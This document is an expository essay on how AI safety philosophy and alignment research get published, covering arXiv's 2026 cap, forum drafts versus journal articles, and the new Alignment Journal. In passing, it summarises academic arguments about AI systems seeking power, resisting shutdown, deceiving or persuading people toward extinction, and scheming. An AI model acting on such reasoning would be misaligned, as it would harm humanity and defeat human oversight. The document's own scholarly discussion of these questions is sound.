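On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. The limit applies to all subjects. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. Submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold over the same period, according to Avasthi (2026).

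Very few philosophers or lawyers finish two papers a month, so the limit will rarely stop them. It is more likely to affect prolific computer scientists, or an assistant who posts papers for a whole research group. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Avasthi points out that rejected submissions count towards the two. An author who is unsure whether moderators will see her work as a position paper therefore risks losing half her month's allowance.

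Avasthi objects that arXiv is letting its volunteers' available time set the pace of science. She argues that researchers who use AI can now get from one question to the next in days, and that a monthly quota holds them back. The objection is serious for researchers who run experiments on AI models, where a result can go out of date in months. It is weaker for a philosopher who writes two papers a year and might even benefit from the limit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors send in many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks.

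Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, the limit's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been even higher without the limit, and it doesn't show whether moderators are now working through the queue faster.

### SSRN and PhilArchive

Lawyers and philosophers have their own repositories, and neither requires peer review before posting. American law professors usually post their drafts on SSRN, which began with the social sciences and is owned by the publisher Elsevier. Philosophers can use PhilArchive, which is linked to PhilPapers, an index many of them use to look for work on a subject. A position paper on AI safety that arXiv would turn away can go on either site.

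Authors who use these sites reach different readers. A law professor's draft on SSRN will be easy for other law professors to find, including those who might later write letters for her tenure file, but a machine-learning researcher who checks arXiv every morning may never see it. Some authors will want to post in both places, and those whose papers arXiv won't accept have to find another way to reach engineers.

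AIES welcomes papers that have already appeared on SSRN or arXiv, and FAccT also allows preprints. Either site would also suit the link that AIES requires, since a paper in a repository is more likely to stay online for two years than one on a personal page at a university the author may leave. Grant applicants can cite preprints more safely now that Australia's main research council has dropped its ban on citing them.

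Some university repositories are another option. After the 2025 rule, Stanford Libraries invited the university's computer scientists to put review and position papers in its repository, which immediately gives each one a permanent identifier (a DOI). That makes a paper easy to cite, but few people browse a university repository for new work.

SSRN and PhilArchive may not stay this open. Boboris reports that open repositories in general are receiving many more papers per author, and any site that relies on people to check submissions could adopt rules like arXiv's. For now, an author can post a draft on either site within days and then tell safety researchers about it on a forum, which they are more likely to read.

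## The same arguments on forums and in journals

If journals change what philosophers write about AI safety, some of the changes should be visible when comparing a philosopher's forum draft with the published article. Three papers from the CAIS fellowship allow this comparison because they circulated as drafts before *Philosophical Studies* published them in its special issue.

| | D'Alessandro | Gallow | Thornley |
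|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier title | *Is Deontological AI Safe?* | *Instrumental Convergence?* | *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems* |
| Journal title | *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* | *Instrumental divergence* | *The shutdown problem: an AI engineering puzzle for decision theorists* |
| Main result | Unchanged | Unchanged | The same three theorems |
| Largest change | Section on how moral AI differs from safe AI restored, replies to referees added | New title | New title aimed at decision theorists |
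| Current AI systems mentioned | Language models in general | None | Several chatbots |

### D'Alessandro on moral rules

D'Alessandro starts from a principle many deontologists accept, that the moral reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them to the same degree. Creating a person helps cause all the pains and pleasures in that person's life. Unless the pleasures are dramatically greater, the principle seems to forbid having children. An AI system that took this seriously might expect people to use it to create enormous numbers of new beings, for instance by settling other galaxies, and might disable humanity first to avoid taking part. It might instead persuade a few powerful people that humanity should die out.

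D'Alessandro (2023) posted *Is Deontological AI Safe?* as one part of a longer paper and put another part on the EA Forum as *Safe AI and moral AI*. The journal article rejoins them, which accounts for about six of its 24 pages, so the journal was not the main reason for its length. The reference list grew from 56 works to 89. About ten of the new works support the restored part, and eleven others are about building or testing AI systems that reason morally, so writing for a philosophy journal did not steer him away from technical work.

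Referees changed the paper. D'Alessandro answers their questions in six footnotes, and some of the questions concern steps that his argument needs. In one of his scenarios, an AI system acts now to stop its future self from doing wrong. A referee doubted that a system would feel responsible for later versions of itself, since a human deontologist would have no special reason to prevent her clone's misdeeds. D'Alessandro replies that a modified version would be more like the same person after brain surgery than like a clone. The draft had also imagined an AI system using "perhaps deceptive" means to talk people into extinction, and a referee asked whether a deontologist could permit such methods. In the article, D'Alessandro removes deception from that passage and argues that a sufficiently persuasive system wouldn't need it.

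He made other improvements without crediting a referee. In the draft, he conceded that an AI system that simply minimised its own future wrongs would not be much in the spirit of mainstream deontology. In the article, he cites three philosophers who defend this reading. He also corrected a passage where he had mixed up the numbers of four rules for choosing whom to save. Read literally, the wording implied that saving the larger group was riskier than tossing a weighted coin.

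One change made the paper worse. According to a footnote in the draft, the arguments presumably don't apply to threshold deontology, on which moral prohibitions no longer apply once the stakes are high enough. The article still describes this view but omits the caveat, so someone who reads only the article may think the arguments cover more of deontology than they do.

Other changes suit a philosophy journal without affecting the argument. "X-risk and s-risk scenarios", forum shorthand for risks of extinction and of suffering on a vast scale, became "catastrophic harm scenarios". D'Alessandro also dropped a note on an essay from the website Edge, in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined a superintelligent AI deciding, out of benevolence, that humanity should not continue. The essay was an obvious forerunner of D'Alessandro's scenario. The article's references also omit a related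 paper that a forum reader had written and recommended, and that D'Alessandro had said he would incorporate. However, the article still cites several preprints and at least two unpublished manuscripts.

The forum may have influenced one addition to the published article. The draft discussed libertarian deontology, which centres on people's ownership of themselves, in its last footnote. In a forum exchange with readers who hoped to make AI safe by having it respect "boundaries", D'Alessandro pointed out that their idea had much in common with this tradition. The published article discusses libertarian deontology in two paragraphs of the main text, which include a new worry about hobbyists who engineer deadly viruses in their garages.

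### Gallow on random desires

Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflates. Resources might be useful to an AI system whatever it wants, but it doesn't follow that the system would rationally try to get them. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his own goals, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure.

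To test the second claim, he treats the system's desires as random, in the sense that we expect it to like every possible world equally and learn nothing about how much it likes one world from how much it likes another. Given any two plans, the system is therefore equally likely to prefer either, even if one preserves its life and the other ends it.

He finds a bias towards choices that lead to more choices, but this is not the same as a wish to survive. Suppose a system can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, choose again. A system that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play, because more of the possible plans begin with playing.

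Some forum readers thought the reasoning unrealistically assumed that liking one world tells us nothing about liking others, since anyone who likes a world will usually like a nearly identical one. Another reader argued that comparing pairs of complete plans is the wrong test, because each plan in a pair could be equally likely to be the better one even though almost all of the best plans begin with the same step.

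A simplified version of that reader's example shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI system cares about a single number, which starts at zero, and is equally likely to want it high or low. The system has ten moves. Each move can change the number by 0.01, or the system can spend its first move improving its technology, after which each move can change the number by 0.1. For any two plans that end at different numbers, the system is equally likely to prefer either. But whether it wants the number high or low, its best plan begins with better technology, because it can then reach 0.9 or −0.9 instead of 0.1 or −0.1.

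The example works only because the system's desires follow a pattern in which, if it likes 0.2 better than 0.1, it will like 0.3 better still. Gallow's assumption rules out such patterns, so the two criticisms support each other. In the comments on the draft, Gallow replied that he had proved something about every decision the system could face. He added that a pull towards plans with more choices would work against a pull towards predictable ones, and that he had no idea which would be stronger in the reader's original example. He told another critic that he had spread the probabilities in the most natural way he could find, and asked for a better one.

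The manuscript that Gallow posted under the new title matches the draft almost word for word. He corrected the year of a citation and a few phrases, but in the main text he keeps the assumption and answers neither criticism. Perhaps the referees never raised them. They may also have thought the assumption fair, because Gallow states it openly and Bostrom's argument arguably needs something like it. The new title, *Instrumental divergence*, is catchier but slightly overstates the result, since Gallow still finds three ways that agents with random desires converge.

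### Thornley on the shutdown button

Thornley mainly changed which readers he addresses. A March 2024 version, still called *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, already opened with the two traditional branches of decision theory. In the published article, he uses the shutdown problem to argue for "constructive decision theory", roughly the study of how we should want artificial agents to choose. This gives decision theorists a reason to see an engineering problem as part of their own subject.

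It is unclear whether the journal prompted Thornley's opening. He wrote it before the journal accepted the article in April 2024, but he may have had referees in mind. A note on his manuscript records the old title. His October 2023 LessWrong post, published under the name EJT, has the later title, perhaps because he renamed it.

He published his answer to the problem separately. He ends the March version by noting that the theorems can guide the search for solutions, but he had already proposed one on the forum in February 2024. That 42-minute post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, drew 33 comments. The article on the problem appeared online four months later, so an engineer following the forum could read his proposed solution before most philosophers had seen a published version of the problem.

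None of the three authors gave up a conclusion, and the clearest changes of substance are in D'Alessandro's paper. But three pairs can't show what journals do in general. They come from one fellowship and one special issue, the journal accepted all three, and the authors were writing for philosophers from the start. The most worrying effect is that philosophers may drop subjects they consider unpublishable, and this kind of comparison would miss it because they would leave no drafts to compare.

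### Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the best-known arguments about AI risk without a journal or a publisher. In 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, he circulated a long report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

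| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
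| This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give a probability of about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, organised its own review of his report. *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked experts for short answers and some rough probabilities, and told them that Carlsmith would normally see their replies so that he could improve the next version. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) dated his review August 10. As with the comments on *Law-Following AI*, the reviewers knew whose work they were reading and could not block its publication. But a reviewer who has to put a number on each claim can't give only a general verdict, and many journals ask less of their referees.

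Other researchers used the report long before a press published any of it. Gallow cited it as a manuscript in his 2023 draft. The forum post *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* uses Carlsmith's account of the threat as its framework and applies Gallow's distinction between what is useful to have and what is rational to pursue.

However, Gallow writes that Carlsmith concludes that humanity's disempowerment is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent agent, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 5% or 10%. Even if people can build such systems and want to, Carlsmith's other four probabilities multiply to about 10%. Gallow's sentence is the same in his draft and later manuscript, so neither forum readers nor referees seem to have corrected it.

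A shorter version of the report came out in 2025 as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection from Oxford University Press. Four years is slow even for philosophy journals, but the delay did Carlsmith little harm because his employer wanted the report itself. An assistant professor who had spent a year on it would have needed the chapter published before her tenure review.

### Whether papers are worth the time

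AI safety researchers disagree about whether work like this needs a peer-reviewed version. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports views on both sides. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but the article criticizes the circle of researchers that Coefficient Giving supports.

The most common complaint is about time. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the Alignment Research Center, describes how someone who expects AI to match human abilities within two years might feel: "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and compares that to three years in other fields. Publication is slow, but researchers can post a draft first, as the three philosophers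 did. Skipping the journal may not save much writing time either. Thornley's forum post takes 42 minutes to read and can't have been quick to write.

Another objection is that journal publication favors problems an author can finish and defend to referees, whether or not they are the most important. Gallow's article gives this some support. He proves theorems about desires drawn at random, which are easier to referee than forecasts about training, but he ends by calling for empirical work on which desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. One of his forum critics thought only the distribution of those likely desires mattered, because developers train AI systems rather than picking their desires at random.

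A defender of papers could reply that critics found the weak assumption because Gallow had stated it so exactly, and that a looser essay on whether AI will seek power would have given them less to attack. But he had stated it just as exactly in the forum draft, before any referee read it. His precision more likely came from his training as a philosopher and from knowing that he was writing a paper.

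David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish at the usual machine-learning venues. In a 2023 LessWrong post, he listed three common answers: the people they want to talk to already work with them, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to do it. None of the three was that peer review makes research worse.

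The first answer worries critics most, because people who talk only to their colleagues won't reach anyone else. According to Krueger, some unsupported claims on LessWrong lead established academics to conclude that its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", the point where someone knows little but is very confident. Defenders of the forum can point to its quick, detailed and good-natured discussions, such as the comments on Gallow's draft. However, membership of the Alignment Forum is limited to people who have earned the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. An outsider may find a journal's rules easier to understand.

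Peer review can also stop authors from rediscovering what others already know. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, keep reinventing existing methods. D'Alessandro similarly encouraged forum readers interested in "boundaries" to look at the philosophical literature "before trying to reinvent everything from scratch". But referees can catch only repetitions of work they know. A philosopher may miss an old idea from machine learning, and a machine learning researcher is just as likely to miss one from philosophy.

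The value of peer review also depends on the reviewers. Transformer reports that overworked computer scientists increasingly leave reviews to ChatGPT, and that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has condemned the practice. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, says people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. In machine learning, a conference may therefore do little to spread an important paper. A philosopher has more to gain from formal publication, because many of her colleagues don't follow AI researchers online.

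Some critics worry more about groupthink than about repetition. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming" AI systems with the ape language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did. The paper notes that a small, overlapping set of authors who know each other well wrote most of the papers reporting scheming. Outside referees could help, but a journal issue whose guest editors and authors come from the same fellowship might not.

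In the cases above, referees and forum readers noticed different things. D'Alessandro's referees knew the debates about deontology and pressed him on personal identity and manipulation. Gallow's forum critics considered how an AI system would act over many steps and saw a problem that his later manuscript leaves open. An author who wants both kinds of criticism should probably post on a forum first. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, went to a journal first. One author announced it on the EA Forum after *Philosophical Studies* had accepted it, when readers' objections could no longer do much to change it.

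### Philosophers at companies and institutes

Some philosophers no longer need to publish in journals because they have taken jobs outside universities. Amanda Askell went to OpenAI after a doctorate at New York University and later moved to Anthropic, where she leads work on the character of its AI model, Claude. She is the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, a long document about how Claude should think and behave. Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, wrote parts of it. The constitution covers familiar philosophical subjects such as honesty, obedience and moral uncertainty, and it affects more people than any article in *Ethics*. But it would count for little in a tenure file because it is an unrefereed company document with several authors.

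Researchers who leave universities can still publish in journals. Iason Gabriel taught at Oxford before he joined DeepMind, and his 2020 article on AI, values and alignment appeared in *Minds and Machines*. D'Alessandro cites it. Robert Long, one of the CAIS fellows, now runs Eleos AI, a research organisation that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. It publishes its work mainly as reports and preprints.

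There is no good evidence that journal requirements caused any of these moves. Askell left straight after her doctorate, so no tenure committee had turned her down, and Gabriel kept publishing in journals after his job stopped depending on it. Companies have other attractions, such as higher pay. By Transformer's estimate, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, although some employees report having little more access than academics do. Surveying philosophers who left could help show how much journals mattered, but the survey would also need to include people who left for other kinds of work.

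Companies also screen what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than quality, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Critics make similar complaints about journals, although a referee may reject a paper because its argument seems weak, while a communications team may block a strong one that would embarrass the company.

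Other philosophers have changed subject without leaving academia. Thornley wrote on his LessWrong profile, while he was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, that his work had mostly been about the moral importance of future generations and would mostly be about AI from then on.

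## A new journal meant to give alignment research academic credit

A philosopher who posts a paper on a forum may get excellent criticism, but a promotion committee won't give her credit for it. The Alignment Journal opened to all authors in October 2026. Its founders want people who know the alignment literature to review papers like hers, and they want universities to treat the published papers as ordinary journal articles.

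### From announcement to open submissions

The journal grew out of a smaller experiment, Proceedings of ILIAD, run by the organisers of the ILIAD conference series on the mathematics of alignment. The proceedings began with an issue of nine workshop papers and were meant to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. For the second issue, linked to a conference in August 2025, the organisers offered to pay reviewers and asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a public summary of it.

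Dan MacKinlay, a former researcher at Australia's national science agency, and Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, announced the full journal in early 2026. *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) asked for authors, reviewers and editors, and Riedel told a commenter that the first submissions might arrive in April at the earliest. The editors did not invite selected authors until September, when they also said they planned to open submissions to everyone the next month. On October 22, as planned, *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) announced that anyone could submit.

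On that day, the Alignment Journal's website listed four papers under review and no published articles. Two of the papers had no reviewers yet, the third had one of the two reviewers it needed, and the fourth had two of three.

Eight senior editors decide what the journal publishes. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI agents, and the philosopher Seth Lazar. The seven advisers include the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, who works on AI safety at OpenAI. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2026, so a dean who has never heard of the journal may still recognise his name.

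The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has added some money, and NTT Research provides in-kind support. The journal currently belongs to Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also runs a research fellowship, but the founders expect it to become independent.

### What the founders think is wrong with existing venues

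In *An Alignment Journal* (April 2026), Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues argued that alignment research needs its own journal. They make the common complaint that traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and add that editors in mathematics or philosophy often don't know the alignment literature or the problems behind it. Machine-learning conferences are faster, but Riedel and colleagues say the reviewers are rushed and give too much weight to short-term gains in what AI can do. A paper that explains why a method should work may do worse there than one that improves a test score.

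Workshops sometimes support good alignment research, but they filter it poorly and cost a lot to attend. They also "do not provide formal publications for career progression". Forums are quick, but only the most popular posts get deep expert criticism, and universities don't reward the experts who provide it.

Riedel and colleagues considered founding a conference but decided against it because authors would have had to wait for a yearly deadline. The organisers also wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines rather than whoever had submitted a paper that year. The editors of the Reinforcement Learning Journal, which serves another field, have since come to a similar view. Papers at the Reinforcement Learning Conference have always counted as journal articles, but until 2026 they were all due by one annual deadline. In October, the journal began accepting papers all year because assigning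 every reviewer at once had meant choosing them by availability rather than expertise (Reinforcement Learning Journal, 2026).

The diagnosis fits technical work better than it fits philosophy. *Philosophical Studies* found referees for its AI safety issue, and the American law reviews that published *Law-Following AI* and *AI Rights for Human Safety* used no specialist referees. Those authors lacked a venue that would consider the next paper at any time of year.

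### Meeting a university's formal requirements

The founders plan to give every article a DOI, which leads readers to it even if the website moves. Authors will use ORCID or something similar, a personal number that distinguishes researchers with the same name, and the journal will have an eISSN, the serial number of an electronic periodical. Although these identifiers don't measure quality, library catalogues and citation databases generally need them to record an article, and a forum post has no serial number to enter on a promotion form that has a box for one.

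The journal is also archival, so authors may not publish the same work in another journal or conference. Alignment Journal listed the arguments for and against this policy in April. Universities respect archival publications more, and readers who look for a good paper will find it under the journal's name. But researchers may not want to commit a paper to a journal that is not yet well known.

This makes a quick acceptance worse for a philosopher than a quick rejection. If the editors reject her paper within weeks, she loses little time and can send it to *Philosophical Studies*, but once she agrees to publish it with them, she can never publish it in a journal her department already respects.

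Workshop and conference papers are eligible if the author has extended them substantially. New theoretical results may be enough, but adding proofs that the conference version left out is not. This rule could help a Hungarian computer scientist who needs a journal version of a conference paper.

Authors must also post a preprint under their own names on arXiv, SSRN, PhilPapers or one of two other sites. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate site doesn't allow. Without these exceptions, some authors could have been unable to get either the preprint or the peer review first, because arXiv's computer science section now requires peer review before it accepts review articles and position papers. "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review", one of the first four submissions, could need an exception because it surveys the weaknesses of more than twenty proposals for controlling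 superintelligent AI.

The preprint rule means reviewers will know who wrote the paper. Riedel and colleagues think hiding authors' names is hopeless anyway, because preprints are public and AI can often guess an author from the text. Economists reached a similar conclusion in 2011, but a philosophy department that values anonymous review might think less of the journal for not having it.

### Reviewers who volunteer and get paid

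Finding willing reviewers is often the slowest part of publishing a philosophy paper. The Alignment Journal's post on AI tools cites a survey in which 75% of editors chose it as the hardest part of their job. The journal's founders respond by looking well beyond the usual contacts. A language model suggests reviewers to the editors, since it can search for expertise across fields and a bad suggestion does little harm. Authors may also propose reviewers, but editors will typically invite only one of them.

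More unusually, anyone can volunteer to review a paper. Once a submission passes the editor's first check, the journal lists it on its website with a button for volunteering. *SciPost Physics*, a successful newer journal, does something similar. The editors still judge each volunteer's expertise. Someone who asks to review a paper will probably read it more carefully than someone who agreed as a favour. The drawback for authors is that if a listed paper never comes out, others can see that it was rejected or withdrawn, and a job candidate may not want to take that risk.

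Reviewers are anonymous during the review, but the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper. One reviewer also writes a review summary, which the founders first called a "reviewer abstract". It appears beside the authors' abstract and explains what the paper adds, where it is weak and who should read it. Authors who can't accept the wording can withdraw the paper if the editor fails to find a compromise.

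For example, in the trial at the 2025 conference, Daniel Herrmann summarized a paper Abram Demski had submitted on when an agent following a particular decision theory would trust its own future choices. Herrmann credited Demski with a useful definition of a "fair" decision problem. He also warned that the theorems need strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic".

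Such a summary could be very useful to a promotion committee, which normally learns only that a journal accepted the paper. But reviewers in the trial were told to describe specific weaknesses rather than give an overall verdict. A candidate's file might then include a signed list of her paper's faults with no statement that the paper is excellent, while a rival's article in *Ethics* comes with no public criticism.

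FORRT's *Diamond Reviewer Pledge*, which asks researchers to review for journals that charge neither authors nor readers, cites an estimate that American academics gave away $1.5 billion worth of reviewing time in 2020. The Alignment Journal plans to be free to both groups as well, but to pay its reviewers. Riedel and colleagues proposed a base fee of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. A reviewer would earn another $100 for each week she beat the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary. For a paper of 20 pages, two reviewers might earn:

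| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Base fee | $500 | $500 |
| Extra for quality | – | $500 |
| Extra for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Summary | – | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |

Reviewers earn much more for care than for speed under the schedule. An excellent report on this paper adds as much to the fee as finishing five weeks early would, which isn't possible. The founders consider about $3,000 a paper reasonable, compared with the roughly $850 they offered in the conference trial. If the journal spends that on every paper it reviews and accepts a third of them, reviewers' fees will come to about $9,000 per published article. Donors will have to cover this, because nobody else pays.

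Riedel and colleagues list several ways paying reviewers could go wrong. Reviewers may argue with editors over what counts as excellent, or suspect that favourable reports earn more. Editors may favour their friends, or prefer short papers because they are cheaper. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money, though they can have it donated to charity. Academics elsewhere might also see the scheme as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". The founders say they will change or drop the payments if the scheme does more harm than good.

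They hope to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month. Riedel called this ambitious and said the journal "won't be that fast at the beginning". The proposed deadline for a first report is four weeks, so they can meet the goal only if reviewers finish early and authors need few revisions. In the conference trial, reviewers sent first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors afterwards, which a bonus for an early first report won't fix. Even three months would be quicker than the 4.2 months authors report waiting for a first verdict from *Philosophical Studies*.

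### Who can publish there

Riedel was cautious at first about including philosophy. When a commenter asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophical work, he replied that publishing in areas with less objective standards was risky for a new journal in technical fields. "Even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning," he wrote. But he also saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and asked for a list of philosophical papers that would make good models.

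By September, the editors had decided to welcome moral philosophy (including metaethics), decision theory, game theory and social choice. Riedel had said that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field, so having Lazar and Kosoy on the board may have helped. The editors' announcement also said that the journal was unlikely for now to review work on the societal impacts, ethics and governance of AI, on how people interact with AI, or on cognitive science.

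The Alignment Journal's main test is whether a paper's central claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Both a theorem and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong" can pass. The launch scope suggests the following about work from the earlier cases, treated as if it were new and unpublished.

| Work | Likely fit |
|---|---|
| Thornley's theorems about the shutdown button | Good: decision theory applied to AI agents |
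| Gallow on AI systems with random desires | Good: a formal test of a well-known argument |
| D'Alessandro on AI systems that follow moral rules | Fairly good: moral philosophy about how to design AI |
| Jones on growth and extinction risk | Poor: about what society should do with AI, not how AI works |
| *Law-Following AI* | Poor: mainly law and governance |
| An experiment on how people react when a chatbot lies | Poor: about people's interaction with AI |

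Philosophers would also gain a place to publish corrections. The editors ask for counterexamples and for refutations of published results. The forum reader who objected that Gallow had compared the wrong plans could have turned that objection into a submission.

Some economists could publish there too, as one of the first four papers shows. "Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents" asks when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI agent's actions, even if none of the reviewers fully shares the user's goals. In the simplest case, each reviewer approves only actions that are at least as good for it as some safe default, and the agent needs every reviewer's approval. Suppose the user's utility is a weighted sum of the reviewers' utilities,

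*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

with no negative weights. An action that leaves every *u* at least as high as before can't lower *U*, so whatever the whole panel approves is safe for the user. The paper proves that a slightly more general condition is both sufficient and necessary, and extends it to panels that tolerate some disapprovals. An economist who studies voting could have written this or could referee it.

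Lawyers and most social scientists gain little from the journal. It would probably reject a paper on how governments could verify an agreement on AI, or on who pays when an AI agent causes harm. The editors also expect to reject most research agendas and position essays without review, as well as tests of model capabilities that lack a theory. Such tests include much of the work a political scientist or psychologist would produce by experimenting on chatbots, although the journal welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models. Lawyers can still publish in law reviews, which are already fast, but social scientists face the longest waits and are among the least likely to benefit.

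### How a new journal comes to count

How soon an article in the journal helps its author depends on the rules she works under. Saint Louis University's philosophy department counts peer-reviewed articles and then judges their quality, so it could credit one immediately. A British university could submit the article to the REF as soon as it came out, if the university's own staff thought it would score well. At the University of Pittsburgh, where a journal's prestige can count as evidence, the author would depend more on outside letters explaining what the journal was.

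Rules based on databases take longer to satisfy. A journal normally needs to have published for two years before it applies to Scopus, one of the two main citation databases, and SCImago calculates its rankings from Scopus data. If the first articles appear in early 2027, the journal could apply in 2029 and might have a ranking in 2030. Until then, a Hungarian evaluator who looks up the journal would find no ranking. An impact factor also takes years, because it counts citations to articles from the previous two years.

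Specialised journals can also have trouble getting into major databases. The philosopher Josefa Ros Velasco co-founded the *Journal of Boredom Studies* in 2021 for researchers studying boredom in a dozen disciplines. In *When the Best Home for a Paper Is Not the Highest-Ranked Journal*, Ros Velasco (2026) writes that whenever she applies to a major database, its assessors worry that too many of her authors belong to the society that owns the journal. She replies that scholars in a small new field naturally know each other. Alignment research is a larger field, but the new alignment journal could easily face the same objection, because the journal, its conference and many of its likely authors and reviewers come from one community.

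*Philosophy of AI*, an open-access journal that Vincent Müller founded with another philosopher, could face the same problem as the Alignment Journal, because it is the official journal of the Society for the Philosophy of AI. It takes philosophical papers on any aspect of AI, from ethics to theoretical philosophy, as long as they are broadly analytic in approach. A philosopher writing about whether governments may use AI agents to enforce the law could therefore submit to it but probably not to the Alignment Journal. A hiring committee could also tell from the journal's title that the article is philosophy. An article in the Alignment Journal would need some explanation in a philosophy department, but alignment researchers would be more likely to see it. Neither journal yet has the recognition of *Philosophical Studies*, which hiring committees have known for decades.

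Reputation is harder for a new journal to acquire than a serial number because it partly sustains itself. The Sooty Empiric's *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students* (2026) tells students that others will judge them by where they publish, though the philosopher who wrote it doubts that journals are good guides to quality. Authors send what they think is their best work to the most prestigious journals, and some referees there apply a higher standard, so the ranking becomes partly accurate. A new journal has to attract good papers before it has any prestige to offer.

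The Alignment Journal's founders hope to avoid this problem with awards, such as an editor's selection and a paper of the year. The journal could then accept a fairly wide range of sound work and still single out the best. A dean can also understand a prize without knowing the field. The founders concede that editors would then award most of the prestige through a process that authors can't easily see or appeal.

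A new journal can succeed. Riedel's example from physics is *Quantum*, which is about ten years old, runs on volunteers and charges a modest fee that authors can easily avoid. His founding team considers it probably the most successful new physics journal of the past twenty years, so it is a best case. A philosopher starting a six-year probation in 2026 can't count on the Alignment Journal's reputation growing as fast as *Quantum*'s did before she comes up for tenure.

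### How the project could fail

In their announcement, MacKinlay and Riedel described how the project could fail. Done badly, it could become a "status-chasing bottleneck", with researchers competing for its approval instead of doing their work. It could make good alignment research harder to identify, or waste people's time. Poor coordination with similar projects could also hinder the field.

To guard against this, they promised to publish the journal's turnaround times, its reviewers' workload and how satisfied authors are. They will continue only if alignment researchers respond well and the editors still think the journal does some good that would not happen without it. That rule is sensible for a donor but may worry an assistant professor, who needs the journal to be well known several years after she publishes in it. Accepted papers will stay online even if the journal closes.

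Money could become a problem after the first year. Riedel expects a good journal to find plenty of funders and a bad one not to need them. A commenter asked what would happen if AI companies offered support to make their own kinds of research more prestigious. Riedel thought the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit of such money, though he would consider personal donations from the companies' current or former employees. The journal already has ties to AI companies, since one senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind and Tsimerman works at OpenAI. An adviser can act as an ombudsman for complaints against editors, but in April the founders had not yet settled their policy on conflicts of interest.

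The founders may also find it hard to reach academics who don't already share their outlook. One reader said the announcement seemed to address LessWrong users, citing phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" and "counterfactually positive impact". Riedel replied that this was just how the team tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording.
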